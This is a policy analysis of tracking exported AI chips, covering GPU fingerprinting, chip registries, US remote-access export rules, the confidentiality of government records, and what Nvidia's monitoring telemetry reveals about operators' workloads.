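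Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs with 10 runs on each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the record and tried to match the other two to it. They identified the correct GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they used the better match of two runs (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

These results show that GPUs of the same model can be told apart, but 24 chips are far fewer than an operator's fleet. Someone estimating the size of site A from fingerprints alone would compare two rounds of 400 chips, which involves 160,000 pairs, of which about 10 are true repeats. If one pair in 10,000 matched by mistake, there would be about 16 false repeats, and the estimate would fall from 16,000 chips to about 6,150. Fingerprints would need a much lower error rate to replace certificates for counting. Tee and Happel expect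 larger fleets to require more measurements of each chip.

They also leave open whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) offers some evidence from a different kind of fingerprint, based on memory delays. The pattern hardly changed while two Blackwell GPUs ran under heavy load, but the test didn't cover aging. Those two GPUs were different products, whereas *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compared two of the same model. Their average delays were almost identical, yet a program could distinguish them every time by the pattern of delays across their processing units. The differences probably come from manufacturing variation and from which units are switched off in each chip. Two GPUs are too few to show that every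 L40 has its own pattern.

Timing also makes the fingerprint hard to use in a location check. Each of Tee and Happel's runs takes about 2.9 seconds. A smuggler who made the program run 1% faster would save about 29 milliseconds. Light in fiber can travel 2,900 km and back in that time, so the saving would be enough to hide a move of that distance.

If these problems are solved, a fingerprint could be harder for a lawful operator to escape than a key. *CPU-Auth* (2026) describes the ideal fingerprint as unique and unchanging. Nvidia also can't replace a fused key in a chip it has already sold, but it can decide how the chip uses the key. In principle, it could let the chip answer with temporary keys or an anonymous form of attestation, but this would not alter the chip's physical behavior. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, notes that software updates can't remove the manufacturing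 variations behind hardware fingerprints. An old fingerprint record could therefore still identify a chip after a new owner replaced all its software.

Fingerprinting a chip may not require help from the operator or Nvidia. Tee and Happel ran their tests on GPUs they rented through the cloud provider vast.ai, and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports that a tenant without administrator rights can take the measurements it describes. Even if a provider hid its chips' certificates, a tenant might recognize a chip it had rented before.

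Seeds offer some protection. In a further test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, Tee and Happel found that different seeds produced clearly different patterns, so someone who saw only one answer to each seed might be unable to tell which answers came from the same chip. But whoever holds the original records could connect the answers, and a tenant could run the same seed every time.

### Chips that don't answer, and chips that do

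A chip can't respond to an identity check until someone has installed it, switched it on and connected it to a network. If the example operator receives 4,000 chips in May but has no power for them until September, its count of responding chips won't rise until September. Anyone who relies on device identities may therefore underestimate how many chips an operator owns, and date its growth from when it installed the chips rather than when it bought them.

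An answer shows that a chip was running at that moment, but not whether it was doing any work. A GPU can sign a report between jobs or when no customer is renting it. The 16,000 identities at site A therefore show how much computing the operator could supply, but half of that capacity might be unsold.

Identities also don't show who uses the chips. If the AI lab left site A and a bank took over the lease, the same 16,000 keys would still respond from the same place. A reader would need account names, ownership records or other information about the customer to notice the change.

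## What registries reveal about customers, and who can read them

A registry could supply the customer names that identity checks leave out if its entries list the chips' tenants as well as their owner. The harm to a lawful operator also depends on who may read the registry.

### What an entry could hold

Proposals differ in what they would record. A full entry for one of the 16,000 chips at site A might look like this:

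| Field | Example | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number or certified key | One H100 | Which ping replies and attestations belong to this entry |
| Seller | A regional distributor | Where the operator buys its chips |
| Buyer | The neocloud | Who owned the chip after the sale |
| Authorized site | The address of site A | The exact building, which a ping might only narrow down |
| End user | The neocloud or the lab | Who uses the chip, if the term includes tenants |
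| Transfers | Moved from site B in June | How the operator shifts capacity between sites |

US officials already have some of this information. Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter files its details electronically. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can read these filings, but the public can't. The filings show what an operator has received over the years, but not what is in its racks today. Ordinary recordkeeping rules don't require inventory logs either. A registry would fill that gap. Ideally, it would also cover chips that one foreign company sells to another, though Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every foreign government would cooperate.

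Someone would have to update the registry entries when chips break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the example operator would replace about 108 of its 24,000 chips a year, or nine a month, so someone reading the registry would not mistake a transfer of 500 chips for routine repairs.

### Rules and proposals that call for such records

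The June text of the Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Secretary of Commerce to verify the ownership and location of exported chips and to keep a record of each chip's location and "current end-user". To compile the record, Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution or export. That could include Nvidia, a distributor, or the landlord of a building where the operator rents space.

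The text doesn't define "end-user". In existing export regulations, the end user is the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods. The neocloud receives the chips at site A and the lab uses them, so this definition doesn't settle which of them belongs in the record. BIS has recently used "remote end user" for a company that rents a data center's capacity, and Commerce might well want the record to include such companies.

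BIS has asked operators for more than this before. Its Data Center Validated End User program, which began in October 2024, let approved data centers abroad receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment, according to Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway*. Capacity Media's *What is the impact of export control regulations on US data centres?* reports that applicants had to submit a customer list and a detailed cybersecurity plan, then file periodic reports and accept on-site inspections once approved. Avellar and Grunewald add that participants had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

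Some conditions required operators to disclose their plans. According to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked in August 2026, operators with a "universal" authorization covering several countries had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between those countries. They also had to notify BIS of data centers they planned to build in new countries, so BIS would have learned of an expansion before competitors could see any construction.

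BIS removed the program in the November 2026 rule on remote access, according to both Holland & Knight and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Two months earlier, Avellar and Grunewald had pointed to the program's inventory records as something BIS could extend to other operators. BIS could still require those records from other operators, but it would have to write the requirement again.

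Their own proposal is a central registry of serial numbers and ownership records. BIS would pick chips from it at random and ask the owners to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. An owner could hardly meet that deadline if the chip were in another country. This check needs a serial number, a contact and perhaps a country, but not a tenant's name. Elsewhere they suggest registering chips at specific locations to make ping results harder to fake.

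The registry would be one of several files, because Avellar and Grunewald also propose an online BIS platform for export documents, inspection photographs, rack maps and reports on customers. An official who could search all of it could identify the lab even if the registry didn't name it, since the registry would connect a serial number to site A and a report on customers might connect site A to the lab. This is the problem of aggregation, in which records that each reveal little reveal much more when combined.

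### Seller, owner and tenant

Suppose a distributor sells 16,000 chips to the neocloud, which installs them at site A and rents them all to the lab. A sales record links the distributor to the neocloud, an ownership record links the neocloud to the chips, and only a rental record links the chips to the lab.

Ownership records can be hard to interpret. A neocloud may set up a separate company that borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to the neocloud. The registry might then list that company as the owner, and a reader would need corporate filings to trace the chips to the neocloud. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters investigate such arrangements in high-risk cases by collecting a buyer's ownership structure, shareholders, directors, intended uses and facility addresses. The exporter would learn a lot about the neocloud but not necessarily anything about the lab.

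This is a serious omission for enforcement. Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026) recounts how data centers in Southeast Asia grew by renting chips to companies in China. A perfect ownership register would have shown those chips with their registered owners at the approved addresses, but not who was using them.

A provisioning audit, another of Avellar and Grunewald's proposals, would name the lab. Twice a year, a cloud provider would report how much computing it had supplied to each customer, and support the figures with billing and usage records. The formula is:

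computing supplied = peak speed per chip × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a numerical precision common in training. If the lab used all 16,000 chips for half a year (15.8 million seconds) at an average of 40% of that speed, they would perform about 10²⁶ operations (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 15.8 million × 16,000), and the report would list that total with the lab's name.

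How much the number reveals depends on where the utilization figure comes from. If the provider measures utilization, the number reflects how heavily the lab used the chips. Avellar and Grunewald would let a provider that can't measure it use a standard assumption instead. A reader who knows the assumption can then divide it out and recover the chip-hours the lab paid for. That reveals the approximate size of the contract but not how busy the chips were.

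They suggest limiting the audits to large customers in high-risk jurisdictions. Suppose the threshold were one million GPU-hours a quarter, or about 460 chips in constant use. Most of the tenants sharing site B would probably fall below it. The lab at site A would exceed it many times over, and the defense ministry at site C would also exceed it, with about 4.4 million GPU-hours. A threshold would spare small tenants and reduce paperwork, but the customers still audited may be those whose names are most sensitive.

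A customer could get around such a limit by splitting its work among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that cloud providers share information, much as banks do to detect fraud. A lawful lab that rents from three competing clouds may not want any of them to learn about the other two. The proposal isn't detailed enough to tell whether the clouds would learn this.

### What the remote-access rule requires

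Until recently, BIS had less reason to ask who rented a chip. It concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity was outside its export rules, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows that exemption and makes a data center's customers relevant to whether the center can buy chips.

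Under the rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center provides more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies from restricted countries (Macau and all countries under a US arms embargo, including China). This is BIS's measure of the combined computing power of a group of chips. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which took the figure from TechCrunch.

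Site B's tenants share eight times as many chips as the threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the access of all companies within the rule's scope, at one data center or across several that operate as a unit. Ten such tenants with 80 chips each could therefore take site B over the limit, so the operator needs to know who owns its small customers as well as its large ones.

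That information goes first to the supplier. Holland & Knight quotes a note in the rule that requires suppliers to get "sufficient information" about a foreign data center's checks on its customers. That information must include whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of these checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

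An operator may refuse to answer, but it might not get the chips if it does. Holland & Knight, WilmerHale and Katten all describe a presumption that the supplier knows of a prohibited use if the operator refuses. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes refusal as a warning sign, and National Law Review explains that the supplier must resolve it before going ahead. Under either reading, a careful supplier would probably hold the shipment until it had an answer or a license.

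None of these accounts mentions a duty to hand over a complete customer list. The neocloud might be able to state that it has checked its customers and that none has an owner in a restricted country. But the supplier has to be able to satisfy BIS and may not want to rely on that statement alone, so it could ask for names and ownership charts, and evidence that somebody checked them. What counts as sufficient will probably become clearer only as BIS answers questions and brings cases.

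The inquiry can also extend to the clients of the operator's customers. According to Holland & Knight, the license requirement covers a data center whose permitted customer trains AI models for a company in a restricted country, or provides models to one. A supplier can therefore ask whom the lab at site A sells to, even if neither the lab nor its owners have any connection with China. The neocloud might not know, and the lab might have promised its clients confidentiality.

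National Law Review reports that chips already installed can come under the license requirement if a data center starts using them for restricted customers. The owner or operator must then obtain BIS's authorization. A neocloud that takes on new tenants every week therefore has to keep checking them and keep records of those checks.

Several provisions send information directly to BIS:

- **Licenses.** Data centers that already provide more than the threshold to restricted companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a license if they want to continue.
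- **Five countries.** Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but someone must send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. WilmerHale puts this duty on the supplier, while Katten puts it on the recipient.
- **Recommendation systems.** Computing provided only for systems that rank or suggest products and content is exempt, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

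A lawful neocloud without restricted customers might never file any of these itself. Its tenants' names could still reach BIS through a supplier's records.

BIS has asked for renters' names in another setting. A rule for chips going to China and Macau, which the Federal Register published in January 2026, requires license applicants to list remote end users that are in any of eight countries or have an ultimate parent in one. The eight include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule concerns exports that need unusual scrutiny, but BIS could use it as a model for a wider requirement to report tenants.

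The November rule may also change, because it is an interim rule and BIS is accepting comments until January 2027. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for all of it, because BIS earlier supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, and Congress has not passed that bill.

The systems compare as follows for site A:

| Record | Status in early December 2026 | Would it name the lab? |
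|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act record | Proposed; optional for Commerce | Only if "current end-user" includes tenants |
| Data Center Validated End User program | Removed in November 2026 | Yes, in the customer list that an applicant gave BIS |
| Avellar and Grunewald's registry | Proposed | No, it would name the owner |
| Provisioning audit | Proposed | Yes, with the amount of computing it used |
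| Remote-access rule | In force | Possibly, in information the operator gives a supplier |

### How far the law protects the records

BIS already handles confidential business information, and federal law largely protects it from requests by journalists and competitors. The law gives much less protection against other readers.

Huizenga's text would apply the confidentiality provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export-control statute, to information collected under the Chip Security Act. It would also require Commerce to ask for comments on how companies should share information securely, and to propose how the rules would work in countries with their own data privacy laws. The instruction to prioritize confidentiality in later enhancements doesn't cover the initial mechanisms or the record of locations and end users, so the 2018 provision would be their main protection.

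That provision, 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), covers information from license applications, reporting and recordkeeping requirements, investigations and other export-control work. BIS must withhold it from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that releasing it is in the national interest, so an operator can't count on being able to block a release.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records. It exempts information protected by other statutes, such as this provision, as well as trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the agency gets from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A list of tenants would usually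 meet that test. The address of a data center that the operator advertises might not, though the export statute could still protect it.

In 2003, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Commerce Department could withhold export license records requested by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a nonprofit. The court allowed this even though the export statute of the time had lapsed and the president was keeping its rules in force under emergency powers. Under a separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, federal employees who disclose business secrets without authorization face dismissal and up to a year in prison.

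Congress has much better access. The chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can request export-control information, and BIS must provide it. The committee may not publish what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that secrecy would be against the national interest. In October 2021, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released totals for licenses to supply two Chinese companies: 113 licenses worth about $61 billion for Huawei, and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for the chip maker SMIC. These totals are much less sensitive than a list of tenants, but their release shows that a committee might publish export information when a political dispute draws attention to it. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, also has access.

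Other agencies can receive the records. Officials who obtain information relevant to enforcing export controls must share it with the agencies that help enforce them, subject to protections for intelligence and law-enforcement sources. Sharing is sensible for catching smugglers, who may also break customs and money-laundering laws. But an operator that gives its tenant list to BIS should expect that officials elsewhere in the government can see it.

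The confidentiality provision limits public disclosure, but a judge may order the government to produce registry records in a lawsuit, usually under a protective order that restricts who can see them. In a smuggling trial, prosecutors might use registry entries as evidence, and the defense may be entitled to entries that help its case. If the missing chips had passed through site B, some of those entries could concern a lawful operator that nobody has accused of anything.

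An operator would have few ways to object, because Huizenga's text would also carry over a section of the 2018 statute that exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging federal agencies in court. A constitutional claim might still be possible, but a neocloud would struggle to sue merely because it thought Commerce was collecting too much.

These rules bind the US government. When a distributor collects tenant information under the remote-access rule, its duty to keep it private comes mainly from its contract with the operator and general privacy and trade-secret law. The operator can ask for a confidentiality agreement before it answers, although a small neocloud may have little bargaining power with a company that supplies scarce chips. A court could also order the distributor to hand over its copy.

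US law doesn't determine what a foreign government does with its own records either. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If site A were in Malaysia, officials in two countries could hold records of its chips under different confidentiality rules.

### The 2021 request for semiconductor data

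Companies have been reluctant to rely on legal protection in the past. In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, Commerce asked semiconductor producers and buyers to complete a questionnaire by November 8. It wanted to find bottlenecks and signs of hoarding. It asked producers for their inventories, backlogs and delivery times, as well as the three largest customers for each main product and the share of sales that went to each.

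The request was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the department had other ways to get the data if companies did not respond. Companies could mark answers as confidential and file a separate public version. Even so, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said its response, filed before the deadline, disclosed no customer-specific data. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two large South Korean producers, also responded and reportedly left out confidential customer information.

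Commerce did not compel the missing answers. In January 2022, it published a summary based on more than 150 responses. The median inventory of important chips held by buyers had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five days in 2021. Commerce could answer part of its question about the shortage with figures that identified no company, even though major producers had withheld their customers' names.

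The episode is weak evidence about how well Commerce keeps secrets, because the producers withheld much of the data it would have had to protect. It does show that companies with good lawyers withheld their customers' identities even from an agency that had promised confidentiality. But the request was voluntary, and those companies had many other buyers for their products. A neocloud that needs Nvidia's chips would find it harder to leave customer names off a form.

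The comparison is also imperfect for enforcement, because Commerce could use industry totals to study a shortage but not to find a missing chip. Someone has to check individual chips, though that person doesn't have to be a government official or know who rents the chips.

### The 2024 intrusion into a chemical-facility database

Hackers pose a separate risk from lawful disclosure. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect other federal agencies from hackers, ran the online Chemical Security Assessment Tool. Facilities with dangerous chemicals used it to report what they held and how they guarded it. Tens of thousands filed initial surveys, and facilities the government considered high-risk also submitted vulnerability assessments and security plans. Federal rules restricted who could see this information and kept it from the public.

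On January 23, 2024, an intruder installed a remote-control program on an Ivanti network device that gave users access to the system. Four days earlier, CISA had ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against newly discovered flaws in Ivanti's products. The intruder used the program several times over two days, and CISA noticed suspicious activity on January 26.

In June, CISA notified companies that the intruder might have accessed facilities' surveys, vulnerability assessments, security plans and user accounts. The files also included personal details that facilities had submitted so that the government could check employees and visitors for links to terrorism. CISA treated the intrusion as a major incident because of how many people and organizations it might have affected.

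Nobody has publicly established that the intruder read or copied any of these files. CISA found no evidence that data had left the system, and said the files were encrypted and the keys were hidden from the kind of access the intruder had. Calling the case a theft of chemical-security plans would therefore be wrong. But CISA couldn't rule out access, so facilities had to decide what to do about security plans the intruder might have seen.

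Like this system, a chip registry would collect addresses and quantities from many companies in one place, and inspectors, auditors and operators would all need ways to connect to it. Encryption seems to have helped in 2024, so good encryption might protect a registry's contents during a similar intrusion. But an intruder who stole an authorized user's password could read whatever that user was allowed to read.

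How long a registry keeps its records also matters. Congress had let the chemical program's legal authority lapse in July 2023, about six months before the intrusion. Facilities no longer had to file reports, but their earlier reports were still in the system.

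## What monitoring data reveals about workloads and their timing

Pings, device identities and registry entries can establish that site A has 16,000 chips and who owns them, but not whether the chips are idle or training a model. Monitoring software measures the chips' activity. Nvidia's service combines those measurements with identity and location checks, so an operator that enrolls to prove where its chips are may also send Nvidia a minute-by-minute record of how heavily they are used.

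### What check-ins reveal on their own

Suppose a landmark server pings every chip at site A once a day, sending about 670 pings an hour at an even rate. If the whole site loses power for three hours, about 2,000 pings go unanswered, and anyone who reads the log can tell to within a few minutes when the outage began and ended. A single server that takes ten minutes to restart will probably leave no trace, because the landmark has only about a 6% chance of pinging one of its eight chips in that time.

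Besides new and relocated chips, the log can reveal routine maintenance, for example when a block of servers stops responding on the same night every week. None of this reveals what the chips compute.

The logged delays might also reveal a little about which days a site was busy, if busy servers take longer to sign their replies. A landmark can prevent most of this leakage by keeping only the shortest of several delays, or by recording only whether the chip passed.

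Nvidia's agent exports data every minute by default, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*, which is far more often than a daily ping. Nvidia's *Release Notes* describe a signal that the agent sends with each export to show that it is running, and the dashboard displays when the service last had contact with each machine. A ten-minute restart would therefore appear as a gap of about ten signals. The agent also reports when the machine last booted, to the second.

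### What Nvidia's agent collects

Nvidia publishes a list of around 100 items that the agent collects, with a reason for each. A little under half describe the machine, and the agent collects them once or when something changes. The others are measurements that it takes repeatedly. They fall into the following groups:

| Group | Examples | Nvidia's main reasons | What a reader might infer |
|---|---|---|---|
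| Network | Host name, public and private addresses | Finding machines in logs, tracing outside access | Site and network layout |
| Identity | GPU and disk serial numbers, lasting machine identifier | Warranty claims, inventory, replacements | Which machines the operator has moved or replaced |
| System | Boot time, operating system, driver version | Uptime, frequent restarts, compatibility | Maintenance dates and outdated software |
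| Power | Current draw, total energy, power limit | Policy, billing, energy accounting | When work starts and stops |
| Memory | Amount used and free | Scheduling jobs, warning of shortages | Whether a model is loaded |
| Arithmetic units | Activity for each number format | Performance tuning | Type of job |
| Traffic | Data sent between GPUs, and between a GPU and its server | Finding bottlenecks and imbalances | Whether chips are working together |
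| Health | Temperatures, memory errors, faults | Finding parts that are about to fail | Failure rates and cooling problems |

Most of these reasons are ordinary engineering ones. An operator with thousands of GPUs needs to know which are overheating, and a chip that is slower than the rest can delay a large job. But some involve learning about workloads. Nvidia collects data on total energy use partly to understand "which workloads or tenants consume the most power over time", and on used disk space partly to understand "workload footprint".

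The list has no field for a customer's prompts, training data, code or model. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only software that collects only machine telemetry and state data, and has published its source code so that operators can check. Names can still reveal a customer. If the example operator included the lab's name in its servers' host names, the agent would send that name to Nvidia, even though no field is meant for it.

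Nvidia also plans to use some of the data itself, gathering anonymous fault signals from all installations to predict failures. This could help operators too, since one company rarely sees enough failures of one kind to learn much from them.

### What an operator can withhold

Nvidia described the telemetry as "customer managed and customizable" when it introduced the service, and the settings largely match that description. An operator can separately leave out metrics, events, machine information and health details, and can switch off individual components. In one of its examples, Nvidia switches off the profiling component, which appears to supply the readings for individual arithmetic units.

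An operator can also export data as rarely as once a day. Each export covers only the previous minute by default, so an operator that changed only the interval would apparently send one minute of readings a day.

Even one reading a day is enough to tell a day of training from an idle day, because the agent reports the total energy each GPU has used since its driver last loaded. Subtracting one reading from the next gives the energy used between them. An H100 that averages 640 watts uses about 55 megajoules a day, while one that idles at 100 watts uses about nine. An operator that wants to hide its schedule would have to leave out the energy counter as well.

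Without network access, the agent can run in an offline mode that saves readings to files on the operator's machine. Operators can also unenroll a machine, after which the agent stops exporting data, according to Nvidia's *Usage*.

The agent keeps readings on the server for 24 hours by default, while the service keeps its copy for 365 days unless the operator changes the period, according to Nvidia's *Settings*. With the 365-day default, an intruder who got into the account once could see a year of activity at site A. According to the release notes, customers can now download all their Fleet Intelligence data, including the metrics, through a programming interface, so a stolen access key with enough privileges could be as useful as a password.

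### What an audit needs

An audit of where chips are and which chips they are would not need most of these readings. The service can produce an inventory report, whose fields appear in Nvidia's *Get inventory report*. For each server, it can include:

- the number, model and serial numbers of the GPUs
- the compute zone, host name and network addresses
- a city, country, latitude and longitude
- the result of the latest integrity check
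- when the operator enrolled the server and, if applicable, when it left the service

The report has no fields for power, utilization, memory use or the activity of arithmetic units. Nvidia can sign the report so that anyone can confirm that the service produced it and nobody has changed it since. Nvidia's *Reports* recommends signed reports for regulatory compliance and audits.

An operator can limit a report to one compute zone, so a report on site A need not include the defense ministry's servers at site C. This helps with privacy, but a valid signature therefore doesn't prove that the report covers every machine the operator has. An inspector would need another record, such as a list of exports, to notice that some were missing.

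Nvidia's requirement for non-US neoclouds leaves several things unclear:

- **The report.** BIS might accept the signed inventory report, or it might ask for more.
- **The settings.** A neocloud may or may not be able to switch off the workload readings and still meet the requirement.
- **Offline mode.** A signed report has to come from Nvidia's service, so an operator that never sends data can't get one. Whether its own files would count instead is unknown.
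- **Retention.** Nvidia or BIS might require operators to keep their data for a minimum period, so that auditors can look back.

How Nvidia checks location is also still unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. Latitude and longitude are optional in the inventory report, but the agent sends a machine's public network address by default, and anyone can look up an approximate location from that address.

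Until Nvidia clarifies the rules, the default settings will probably determine how much most operators disclose. A large cloud provider may have staff who review every setting, but a small neocloud that installs the agent with those defaults will send nearly everything on the list.

It is also unclear who would install the agent on machines that a tenant controls. The agent runs inside the server's operating system, and a customer that rents a whole site, like the lab at site A, may insist on running its own operating system. The neocloud would then have to persuade the lab to install software that reports to Nvidia. Nvidia also offers the service directly to tenants, who can share their data with their cloud provider to get help with faults. According to Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing*, a tenant has to share at the level of its whole organization. A lab that rents from several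 clouds should therefore check whether one provider could see its machines at the others.

### Recognizing training and serving

Thousands of chips work in step to train a large model. Each chip processes its share of the data, the chips exchange results, and then they all start on the next batch. If one chip fails, the others usually have to wait or go back to a saved copy of the model. So readings from chips in the same job tend to rise, fall and stop together.

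A reader can use this to find individual jobs. If 64 servers at site B all become busy in the same minute, stay busy for three days and then all go idle in the same minute, they are probably running a single job on 512 chips. The reader learns roughly how much capacity one tenant is using, even if the data doesn't name the tenant.

Serving a finished model to users, or inference, usually looks different because demand follows the users' day. A service with mainly European customers will be busiest during the European day and evening. At night the arithmetic units may be nearly idle while the memory stays almost full, because the operator keeps the model loaded for the next request. Someone with only power readings might mistake those chips for unused capacity, but memory readings would show that they are in use.

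Here is how a few months at site A might look, with invented but plausible figures:

| Period | Average power per chip | Arithmetic activity | Traffic between chips | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1–9 | 120 W | Low, with short bursts | Low | The lab is testing the cluster |
| May 10–July 8 | 640 W | About 40%, steady | High and regular | The lab is training a large model |
| July 9–20 | 350 W | Uneven, in groups of servers | Mixed | The lab is running many smaller jobs |
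| From July 21 | 250–500 W | Rises by day, falls by night | Moderate | The lab is serving users |

Someone who saw this record in late July would suspect that the lab had finished a model and either released it or was about to. The four periods together are stronger evidence than any one alone, because labs often test, train, adjust and serve a model in that order.

The number formats a chip uses also hint at its workload. Storing numbers in more bits makes calculations more precise. Weather models and other scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, while AI models work well with 16 bits or fewer. The agent separately measures the activity of the units for several formats. Nvidia associates the 64-bit units with scientific computing, the 16-bit matrix units with both training and inference, and the integer matrix units with "quantized" inference, which uses models whose numbers have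 been rounded to make them cheaper to run.

Heavy 64-bit activity would therefore be good evidence that site C was running simulations rather than a chatbot. Integer activity would suggest that a finished model was in use. Sixteen-bit activity is much less informative because it is common in both training and inference. Some labs also train partly with 8-bit floating-point numbers, and Nvidia's list has no separate field for them.

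### When the patterns mislead

Many jobs don't fit the simple pattern. A lab might use a trained model to process millions of stored documents, which could keep every chip busy for weeks without a daily cycle. A service with users around the world may stay busy overnight. In reinforcement learning, a common way of improving a model after its main training, the model generates many answers and then learns from the ones that score well, so chip activity may alternate between resembling serving and resembling training.

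Even an accurate method of classifying jobs could mislead someone who applied it to a mixed site. Suppose a program recognizes 95% of large training runs and mistakes 5% of other jobs for one. If 50 of 1,000 jobs at site B are large training runs, the program will flag about 48 of them. It will also flag about 48 of the other 950 jobs, so half of its alarms will be false.

The same program would do much better at site A, where the reader already knows that an AI lab rents everything. If the lab spends half its weeks on large training runs, 95% of the program's flags will be correct. A tenant's name from a registry or a news story therefore makes the same telemetry more informative.

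Changes in a familiar pattern may be easier to interpret than the pattern itself. A rival might be unsure what site A has been doing for the past two months but still notice that it stopped on July 8.

### Estimating the size of a training run

The formula for a provisioning audit also works for an outsider with the right readings. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If all 16,000 chips at site A run for 60 days (5.18 million seconds) at 40% of that speed, the estimate is:

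16,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (5.18 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations

That is more than three times the 10²⁵ operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A reader who knows the number of chips could therefore infer from the start date, end date and utilization that the lab was probably training one of the larger models.

If the reader misjudges the length of such a long run by two days, the estimated total number of operations changes by only about 3%. Utilization is harder to get right. At 35%, the total would be 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 45% it would be 3.7 × 10²⁵.

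The estimate also depends on choosing the right field. The ordinary "GPU utilization" reading typically measures the share of time a GPU is running any program. During training it can be close to 100%, even if the arithmetic units are doing only 40% of the work they could. Putting 100% into the formula would give 8.2 × 10²⁵, about two and a half times too much. The activity of the matrix units is a better guide, and the agent also reports each chip's clock speed, which helps correct for chips that run below their peak.

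A reader without utilization data could assume a figure between 30% and 50%, which gives 2.5 to 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That range is narrow enough for many purposes, so the most important readings are those that show when the run took place. A log of pings alone would give the number of chips but not those dates.

The total reveals the size of the run but not the size of the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a short piece of text) the model learns from. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁵ by six gives 5.5 × 10²⁴, the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. The lab could have trained a model with 400 billion parameters on about 14 trillion tokens, or one with 200 billion parameters on about 27 trillion. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the parameters in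 use count.

Some operations may also not contribute to the finished model. The lab may have to repeat several hours of work after a crash, or abandon a run that goes badly. But it may also do part of the work at another provider, in which case the estimate for site A would be too low.

### Readings that operators left open

Some operators and tenants have already exposed similar data by mistake. The security firm Lava found the 12,000 exposed GPUs through DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia tool that publishes readings from a server's GPUs for other monitoring programs to collect. Nvidia's agent draws many of its readings from the same underlying software. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026), the exposed readings included temperature, utilization, memory use, power consumption and errors. All the servers sent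 these readings unencrypted and without requiring a password.

Lava researcher Michael Katchinskiy concluded that an attacker could tell what hardware a server had, how heavily it was used and whether it was producing errors. Lava carried out four scans between March and May 2026. Nearly 60% of the GPUs showed zero utilization when Lava observed them, The Vanguard USA reports. A GPU between two jobs also shows zero, so their owners may still have had work for them. Four scans are too few to reveal a daily cycle, but someone who collected the readings every minute could look for the patterns at site A.

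Lava also found 12,096 servers that exposed data from high-speed network adapters through another program, Node Exporter. These adapters connect servers to one another, so their activity could help show which servers are working together on a large job.

A cloud provider could configure its own monitoring carefully and still have its hardware exposed by a tenant. Voltage Park, which rents out GPUs, had the largest group of exposed servers. The company confirmed that its customers had installed all of the public DCGM Exporters and most of the public Node Exporters.

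Fleet Intelligence is safer by default, because other machines can't connect directly to the agent. However, an operator can make the agent's readings available over its network without encryption, so other monitoring tools can collect them. If its firewall then let in outside traffic, the operator could repeat the mistake that Lava found.

### The dispute over workload verification

So far, these readings have come from monitoring that operators chose or Nvidia now requires. A separate dispute concerns whether the US government might one day ask for workload information under the Chip Security Act.

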